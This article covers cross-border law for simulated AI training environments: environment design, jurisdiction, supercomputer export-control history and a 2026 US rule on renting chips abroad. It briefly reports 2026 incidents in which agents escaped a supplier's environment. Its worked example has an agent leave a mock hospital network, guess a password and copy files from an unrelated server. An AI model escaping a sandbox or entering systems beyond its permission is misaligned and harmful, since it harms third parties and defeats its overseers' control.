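# Cross-border governance of simulations of advanced AI systems: jurisdiction, export controls and the limits of national regulation

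## What a simulated environment is, and how one run comes to span several countries

Cross-border governance of AI simulations is states' effort to regulate how companies train and test advanced AI models in simulated environments when the companies, computers, data and people involved are in more than one country. A simulated environment is a setting built in software for this training and testing, such as a mock company network, a set of invented people or a working copy of a website. Governments have mostly applied laws they wrote for other purposes, including export controls on computer chips, data protection law, product rules for AI and criminal law on hacking.

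Those laws are generally tied to a place or a company, and a run (one session of training or testing a model in a simulated environment) often involves several of each. A developer, the company that builds the model, can buy the environment from a supplier in a second country, rent computers in a third and fill the environment with records from a fourth. The host country, where the computers are located, may have no other connection with the work.

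### Kinds of simulated environment

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment of this sort as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and with which a model can interact. Unlike a dataset, it changes in response to what the model does. Their formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by trial and score, and has seven components:

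$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle$$

At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$. The observation function $\mathcal{O}$ gives the model a partial view of that state, $o_t$ from the set $\Omega$, such as a web page or the output of a command. The model picks an action $a_t$ from the permitted set $\mathcal{A}$. The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function $\mathcal{R}$ returns a score $r_t$. In training, the developer adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$, where the discount $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later scores count for less. In a test, the loop is the same but the weights don't change.

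Under this definition, the states are on the machine that runs the environment and the weights are on the machine that runs the model. Only actions, observations and scores have to pass between the two machines, so they can be in different countries.

Many environments train agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website. The developer tells the agent to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, the agent clicks and types through simulated listings, and a program called a grader checks the answer. Other suppliers have copied Excel or a Bloomberg terminal. *FutureWorld* (2026) lists several environments from academic research: WebArena rebuilds working websites,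 AppWorld has apps with fictitious users, and WorkArena sets office tasks in business software. All of these are closed, with no live connection to the outside world. Closure is a design choice, though, and FutureWorld itself is a live environment that scores agents on real-world outcomes.

Companies and governments test hacking ability in cyber ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes these as controlled environments that replicate a company's network layout, system of user accounts and monitoring tools. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A range has to be realistic to be useful,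 so an agent that can take one over has at least part of what it would need to attack a real network. Suppliers also sell ranges to armed forces for exercises.

Epidemiologists and transport planners have long used synthetic populations, which are older than language models. The builder starts from census tables, survey answers or medical files and generates artificial people whose ages, incomes or illnesses match the statistical pattern of the originals. In newer versions a language model plays each person, so a developer can have an agent deal with thousands of simulated patients or voters. The artificial people need not correspond to real individuals, but the builder usually had to obtain and process real people's records to create them, and a careless method can reproduce some of those records nearly intact.

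An environment need not contain any such records. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports training search agents in fictional worlds generated by fixed rules, without humans or language models, and finds that the skills carry over to searching the real web. Such an environment gives a data protection authority very little to regulate. Li and colleagues also describe environments in which a neural network generates the simulated world. These environments have their own weights and probably need the same specialised chips as the model being trained.

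### The parts of a run and why they separate

The model runs on accelerators, chips specialised for AI such as Nvidia's H100. The simulated environment, such as a copied website or a mock network, is ordinary software that runs well enough on ordinary servers. The model and the environment exchange short messages, mostly text and screenshots, and a delay of a fraction of a second between continents rarely matters when an agent takes several seconds over each step. Developers therefore have no strong technical reason to keep both in one building, though many will for convenience.

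The accelerators go where electricity, land and permits are available, and many developers rent them. A developer that rents accelerators abroad must copy its model's weights to the host country, at least for the duration of the run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let customers restrict where a model processes their requests, although Anthropic's setting offered only "us" and "global", and "global" does not specify a host country.

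Barber and Denain found that suppliers often deliver the environment as a Docker container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run on another machine. A supplier can hand over that file, or keep the environment on its own servers and let the developer's agent connect. If the two companies are in different countries, handing over the file sends software across a border. A supplier that hosts the environment instead provides a service from its own country, and the agent's actions take effect on the supplier's machines.

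Developers buy environments partly because building them takes many people. Contracts often run to six or seven figures in dollars per quarter, according to Barber and Denain, and an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Suppliers and developers therefore both have a reason to let one environment go to several customers, possibly in several countries. Suppliers may also be far from the developers. Irregular, which supplies security test environments to American developers, is based in Tel Aviv, and Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that most of Irregular's 25 staff at the time worked in Israel. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reported that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all named Irregular's environment as the one their agents escaped from in the 2026 incidents.

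A simulation's data may come from a different country than the one where its builder works. For example, a hospital simulation meant to teach an agent German billing practice needs German records, even if it is built elsewhere.

### Who may make the rules, and who can enforce them

International lawyers distinguish between two state powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to investigate, seize and punish, which normally stops at the border.

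A state can claim authority to make laws on several bases. The most common is territory: Malaysia may regulate a data centre in Malaysia, whoever owns it. Under the closely related effects principle, a state regulates conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, as when someone operates a computer in one country and damages a hospital's system in another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), citing a standard American restatement of the law, treats effects as part of the territorial principle. Under the nationality principle, a state regulates its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The protective principle covers foreign conduct that threatens the state itself, such as counterfeiting its currency or spying on it. Governments that regard advanced AI as a security matter have an interest in interpreting this principle broadly.

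Computing companies can be bound by their home country's laws even when they operate abroad. Tech Policy Press explains that the US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data under their control wherever they store it, and that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. At least two states, Germany and the United States, can therefore claim authority over a German file on an American company's server in Frankfurt.

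The classic case on the gap between the two powers is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The year before, the French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found that no rule of international law forbade Turkey to apply its criminal law to him. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had sailed into its port, but if he had gone straight home, Turkish police could not have arrested him in France.

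States can work around this limit by fining a local subsidiary, barring a company from the market, refusing it a licence or asking another government for help. Richardson and colleagues argue that a legal claim over a data centre gives a state control only where it has enforcement power, a cooperative company or an agreement with the other state. A company with no office, customers or suppliers in a country can often ignore that country's rules with little consequence.

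### Three levels of control over compute

Compute, the calculating capacity used to train or run a model, is the part of a run that governments can most easily find, because it consists of large buildings full of expensive chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides control of compute into three parts: how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that make the accelerator chips.

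Governments have different powers at each level. The host country can inspect the building, seize machines or cut the power. The home state of the owner or operator can order the company to keep records or refuse a customer. The chip maker's home state can stop the next shipment, but it has much less control over chips that have already arrived.

The levels often point to different countries. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which reported on the study by Hawkins and colleagues, 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) in the study had accelerators, and those 132 were in only 33 countries. Nvidia made most of the accelerators. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had a data centre at home run by a domestically owned provider. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the study missed smaller local firms because it counted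 only nine large cloud providers.

Richardson and colleagues examined the second level with a different sample, 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the figures were 27% and 56%. These estimates are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity, which most projects do not publish, and because the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of total investment. Even so, the sample shows why a government that pays for a domestic data centre may find that the United States also has legal authority over the company running it.

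### The vocabulary of export control

The most developed American tool at the third level is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR's terms have narrower meanings than they do in everyday speech.

- **Export:** sending an item out of the United States. Software and technical knowledge count as items, so emailing a controlled design abroad is an export.
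- **Reexport:** sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, for example moving American accelerators from Malaysia to Indonesia.
- **In-country transfer:** a change in who uses the item, or for what, inside the same foreign country.
- **Deemed export:** releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Holders of a US green card are outside the rule.
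- **Licence:** permission from BIS for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For accelerators BIS relies heavily on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power.
- **End-use control:** a licence requirement triggered by what the recipient will do with the item. A server that a company could normally ship freely may need a licence if the seller knows that it will go into a weapons programme.

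US controls on reexport and in-country transfer assume that American jurisdiction stays with an item after it leaves the country. Other states have disputed this. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States lifted the measures within months but kept the general principle, which works largely because foreign firms want to keep buying American products.

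These terms all describe an item or knowledge passing to someone. They fit remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network, badly because the customer never receives the chips. The chips may stay in the same rack with the same operator.

### A worked example

The following run is hypothetical, but each part of it is common. A developer in California is training an agent to do hospital office work.

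| Part of the run | In the example | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, staff and model | A company with its headquarters and engineers in California | United States |
| Environment and ordinary servers | A mock hospital network that the environment supplier built and hosts | Israel |
| Accelerators | Nvidia H100 chips that the developer rents from a local data centre operator | Malaysia |
| Data | Patient records from a hospital group, with codes in place of names | Germany |
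| Outsider | A company server with no connection to the run | Australia |

The German hospital group sends its records to the Israeli supplier, which uses them to generate synthetic patients for the mock network. The developer copies its model's weights to the data centre in Malaysia. During the run, the agent's commands travel from Malaysia to Israel, and the contents of the simulated hospital's screens travel back. The supplier has mistakenly left a route open from the mock network to the internet. The agent follows an address it finds in a file, guesses a password, signs in to the server in Australia and copies some documents from it. Nobody at the developer or the supplier notices until the next day.

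In the variant, the only change is that the Californian company is a wholly owned subsidiary of a parent headquartered in Shanghai. China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It also becomes the sixth state involved, because it can claim jurisdiction over a company behind the run on the basis of nationality.

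## Supercomputer controls and the simulations they were meant to prevent

Decades before anyone trained an AI agent in a mock company network, American officials began restricting exports of fast computers because of what buyers could simulate on them, mainly nuclear explosions and missile flights. A weapons designer who can calculate how a device will behave has to build and test fewer of them. The Washington Post cited a US Energy Department estimate that the high-explosive part of a nuclear weapon took about 180 physical tests for a 1955 design, but fewer than five once designers could compute the result. Fewer tests also give foreign intelligence agencies less to see. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), drew attention to this, citing a 2001 government assessment.

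A supercomputer that can simulate a nuclear explosion can also forecast the weather, and an official can't tell from its specifications which simulation the owner will run. Governments therefore blocked sales of the fastest machines to some buyers and allowed sales of slower ones with conditions attached.

### The Cray for India's weather service

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon. Negotiations over safeguards were deadlocked for a year before India and the United States reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. The machine would cost $15 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, and no non-Western country had bought such sensitive technology before. Some Americans feared that the Soviet Union would obtain it.

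In November 1987 a minister, K. Natwar Singh, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24 that India had asked about. He said the smaller model had the same technology and identical processors, with less capacity, and met India's needs (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had been less satisfied in private. In an October 1987 letter, now in the National Security Archive, he told President Reagan that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements".

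India's Cray supercomputer stayed under direct US security until 1994, and the United States blocked its use in space and nuclear research, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). An Indian recollection in Geospatial World describes an American-appointed gatekeeper who monitored who came in and what they processed. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne radar scene on its own mainframe, but the gatekeeper's presence effectively ruled out using the Cray. When Indian newspapers complained that aeronautical engineers had also been turned away, officials at Cray, the manufacturer, cited the complaints as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to a press report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

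The controls did keep particular people off a particular computer, but they could not stop those people from getting computing power elsewhere. By 1994 India's National Aerospace Laboratory was offering the weather service a standby machine of its own design. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reported that the machine's chief designer, U. N. Sinha, said it would match the Cray's computing power for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million. Sinha was describing his own machine, and he still had to convince the forecasters.

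### Conditions on programs, users and remote connections

BIS later put conditions of this kind into a standard document, the security safeguard plan, which buyers in a group of countries including India, China, Russia and Israel signed before BIS issued a licence. The standard text, in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, required the buyer to use the computer only for approved activities and never to design nuclear explosives or missiles that could deliver them. The buyer could not move or upgrade the machine without permission. Security staff had to monitor it around the clock, approve each user, inspect programs where necessary, delete any that broke the conditions and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials could inspect the site, the logs and the software at short notice.

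The plan also prohibited remote "computational access" unless BIS had authorised it. BIS defined computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Someone who only retrieved stored data, or entered transactions into an approved program as a bank clerk does, did not have it. By this definition, the Californian developer in the worked example has computational access to the chips it rents in Malaysia. In its *General Policy and Processing Guidance*, BIS told exporters to declare every remote user's location and degree of access, and a remote site with full access might have to sign its own addendum.

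American officials had a workable definition of remote use long before the cloud industry took its present form. They could impose it because buyers had to accept conditions to get a licence for the computer. The owner of a machine below the licensing threshold accepted no such conditions and could give anyone access.

Networks also weakened decisions about individual buyers. In 1989 the United States denied Cray a licence to sell to Technion, an Israeli university, because of its research. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reported that a later Cray was to go to a computing centre serving a network of universities, Technion among them. (The Wisconsin Project campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons and generally favours tighter controls.)

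The United States had jurisdiction to prescribe rules for the machine, but not to enforce them in China. The plan gave American officials a contractual right to visit, but they could not enter a Chinese computing centre without China's consent. In January 2002 a senior Commerce Department official testified that the Chinese government dictated the schedule of visits, and GAO reported that more than 700 checks were outstanding.

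### Japan as the other supplier

A buyer who disliked American conditions could look for another seller. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* described Japan as the only other serious producer, so the United States needed it to impose similar terms.

The two governments concluded consultations on supercomputer export controls in June 1991. According to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1991), they defined a supercomputer as one above 195 million theoretical operations per second. They agreed to apply strict safeguards to exports to countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to consult each other before every such sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reported that the safeguards included constant monitoring by security personnel and inspection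 of programs. Washington also hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers.

The arrangement required consultation, and the White House statement mentions no veto. The arrangement came under strain when Washington wanted to allow more sales. The Wisconsin Project obtained a State Department memo proposing to end the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" control level. The memo argued that there was little reason to keep a joint regime if the new threshold left American companies with a near monopoly above it. A government that relies on another supplier country's cooperation has to negotiate with that country when it changes its own rules.

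### Why the thresholds kept moving

American regulators measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explained that this figure indicates a machine's raw speed but not how well it will run a given program. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, were essentially prohibited.

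| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | Most exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

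The last figure is about 974 times the first. Faster ordinary hardware drove the increases. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, above the 1996 limit for a whole computer going to a Chinese military buyer. Computer makers expected to be selling eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS widely by early 2001, and the government set the new threshold just above that, at 28,000.

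Buyers could also join small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because it dealt with individual machines, while people had already built clusters from readily available components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, though it may not have been that fast. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, including in China and India. They also said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

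Two years later GAO criticised the government for relaxing the controls too fast. The President had justified the rise to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell such machines. GAO asked the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get enough comparable machines elsewhere to defeat the control. The State Department replied that clustering had made control impossible. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster does not provide capabilities comparable to a stand-alone supercomputer.

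GAO's two reports are compatible, because a control can fail to stop a determined buyer with good engineers and still deny something useful to a buyer without them. To judge how much each rise in the threshold gave away, the government would have needed to know which countries could run which military simulations, and it did not. The national security agencies had provided few answers when asked for a 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments. Congress required the President to address all potential military uses of the computers he released. His August 2000 report covered 22 uses, while the 1998 study listed 172 that ran at or below the new limit. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the limits of what they could control determined the 190,000 figure. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing requirements.

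### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its consensus rule

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and reached agreement in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary forum whose members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and control them through their own national laws. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an addition to the lists. Russia, one of the countries CoCom's controls were aimed at, is a member. India, which the United States had refused the larger Cray thirty years earlier, joined in December 2017.

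A member could loosen its own rules without consensus. In 2002 the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without Wassenaar's agreement, while the other members were still at 28,000. GAO pointed out that American exporters then needed fewer licences than their foreign competitors, and State Department officials worried that the move would make later agreements harder to reach. The multilateral threshold later rose to 190,000 too. In December 2005 the members replaced MTOPS with a new measure, Weighted TeraFLOPS, according to BIS.

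Adding items to the lists has been much harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, reports that a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions. A growing number of states and the European Union responded by adopting the proposed controls themselves. The EU's list of September 2025 added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Russia has also blocked new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

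In 2024 American and European officials discussed continuing the Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia, which WorldECR (2024) called "Wassenaar minus one". SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes, which still made small technical updates. Parallel national lists let willing governments act quickly, but suppliers in countries that have not copied the new controls can still sell the item. The United States had the same problem with Japan, but there are now many more possible suppliers.

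### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

BIS returned to supercomputer controls in October 2022, this time targeting China. In 2015 it had stated that a Chinese military university used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) again gave weapons modelling as a reason, including simulations of nuclear explosions and missiles, alongside military uses of AI.

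The new rule is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to send listed chips or computers abroad if it knows that they will go into building, running or repairing a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer by its total theoretical speed within a limited volume:

$$C_{64} \ge 100 \text{ petaflops} \quad \text{or} \quad C_{32} \ge 200 \text{ petaflops}, \qquad V \le 41{,}600 \text{ cubic feet}$$

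Here $C_{64}$ and $C_{32}$ are the system's peak speeds with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, and $V$ is the volume containing it, about 1,180 cubic metres. One petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations per second. BIS's example of this volume is 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high. A rack with a base of 4 by 4 feet takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 racks fit without gaps. If each chip performs 50 trillion 32-bit operations per second, an operator reaches 200 petaflops with 4,000 chips, or ten in each rack.

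Because BIS added up the whole system, this test answered GAO's objection in 2000 that buyers could cluster machines that were each below the limit. Because of the volume limit, however, an operator that split the same 4,000 chips between two distant halls would have 100 petaflops in each, and could argue that neither is a supercomputer. The fixed speed also ages in the opposite way to the old thresholds. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach 200 petaflops, and a definition that suited national laboratories comes to include commercial AI data centres. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that this has already happened in China. The American think tank considers it very likely that Tencent broke the rule by installing Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility used to train a large model, and likely that the machine that trained DeepSeek's V3 model also breaches it. These are the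 think tank's inferences, and BIS's case against an exporter would also depend on what the exporter knew at the time of shipment.

BIS dealt with foreign suppliers by claiming jurisdiction over their products. Under its foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can be subject to the EAR if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. BIS explained that conventional controls would not have been effective because many supercomputer parts based on American technology were made abroad. In 1991 Washington had relied on consulting Tokyo before each sensitive sale. In 2022 it imposed a licence requirement under American law directly on foreign manufacturers, though it said it would adopt multilateral controls if a regime agreed on them.

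The rule has no exceptions for items such as replacement parts, and BIS presumes it will refuse a licence unless the end user is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. As of February 2025, BIS's text extends the rule beyond China to Macau and all of Country Group D:5. The rule still depends on where the supercomputer is located, so if the Shanghai-owned developer in the variant rents a 200-petaflop system in Malaysia, the supercomputer provision does not apply, although BIS's separate controls on accelerator shipments might. The old safeguard plans required the computer's owner to get American approval before a remote user could load a program, but the 2022 provision has no such requirement.

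## The United States rule of November 2026 on renting chips through data centres abroad

From 2009 BIS advised companies that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia. In November 2026 BIS restricted such rentals with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides large amounts of compute to companies from China or another country in Group D:5.

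BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing arrangements in third countries. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign that American agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

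### How Chinese firms rented chips they could not buy

BIS concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that renting out computing capacity falls outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control commodities, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing capacity sends none of these to its customer. BIS took the same view of a foreign user who ran a program on an American server without being able to download it. By that reasoning, a foreign developer receives an export if an American supplier sends it a simulated environment as a file, but not if its agent connects to the same environment on the supplier's server.

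In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip controls. A new provision, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, required a licence to send advanced chips to companies, wherever they were located, if they or their ultimate parents were headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* dates this requirement to November 2023, when the rule took effect. The provision covered chips "for an entity" of that kind, but BIS did not specify whether a chip in someone else's data centre was "for" the company renting it.

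Companies generally assumed that it was not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, and compared this with Meta's entire worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Patel also named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google, so Chinese firms were renting from American cloud companies too.

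In November 2025, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers, so no restricted company received a chip. If BIS's old advice was right, INF Tech needed no American permission to use the chips.

Estimates of the total are less certain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026, which implies a stock of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals. An error in either number would change the percentage.

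### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a much broader control in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Eighteen allies and partners would have qualified for an exception, and most other countries would have faced a national cap. A separate exception for small orders would have let each recipient receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers that the rule took only limited steps towards restricting cloud access.

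Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that, in the meantime, BIS advised exporters supplying a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies to treat this as a red flag, a warning sign they had to resolve. The concern was that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS did not say that every such rental was illegal.

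The rule of November 2026 formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on weights. Weights came under a separate American order in June 2026, aimed at two Anthropic models. The November rule also made it harder for foreign chip factories to treat Chinese-designed chips as uncontrolled. Its main addition is a new section of the EAR, 744.24.

### Section 744.24: which chips and which customers

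The section is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if four conditions hold together:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer or other listed equipment containing one, or associated software or technology.
2. The exporter knows that the item is destined for a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".
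4. It provides that access to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

The first condition covers chips in the EAR's category 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and computers in category 4A090. It also covers equipment that the EAR list elsewhere, for instance as encryption hardware, if that equipment is in a related ".z" category. BIS retained a foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the section also applies to many chips made outside the United States.

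The words "to or for" extend the fourth condition beyond direct customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also required when someone uses the remote access to train or supply models for D:5 companies. If a Singaporean laboratory rents 1,000 H100s to train an agent for a client in Beijing, the data centre provides access for that client, even though the centre has no contract with any Chinese company.

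There are no licence exceptions, and BIS decides applications case by case. BIS can also notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for specified items or destinations.

### The arithmetic of the threshold

TPP is a figure for each chip. The EAR derive it from the manufacturer's stated peak speed:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times L$$

Here $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and $L$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and $2 \times 495 \times 16$ is roughly its official figure of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. An operator passes the threshold when

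$$\sum_i n_i \times \text{TPP}_i > 12{,}000{,}000$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ to which covered companies have access. BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
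| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |

If INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips are B200s, they total about 82.8 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold and equivalent to more than 5,200 H100s. An exporter supplying the same servers for INF Tech's use today would need a licence.

The threshold is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP in the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. That exception limited what a single recipient could import in a year, whereas the new threshold caps the combined access of all covered companies at a data centre. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each from one operator would exceed it, although each would be far below it alone.

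BIS counts "linked data centers" as one. These are facilities that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. For example, an operator that gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, and runs both sites as one system, is over the limit because the total is 14.2 million TPP. BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer sets a maximum volume, so under that definition two distant halls count separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves D:5 customers from the rest.

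A customer could still divide its work among unrelated operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three companies that share no network, each company seems to be below the threshold, because BIS counts by data centre and not by customer. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but not for running thousands of separate tests of an agent, since the tests don't need to communicate with each other.

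The threshold also does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. Just under 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. At that peak speed, the chips could perform up to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a year, though real jobs run well below peak. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year gets far more computing done than one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second needs a licence.

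### What an exporter must find out

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. BIS has made it difficult for exporters to avoid knowledge by not asking. A seller of servers must obtain information on how the data centre screens its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The screening must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included ownership to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

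If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Missing information was much less risky for sellers under the older advice, which left them to spot the warning signs themselves.

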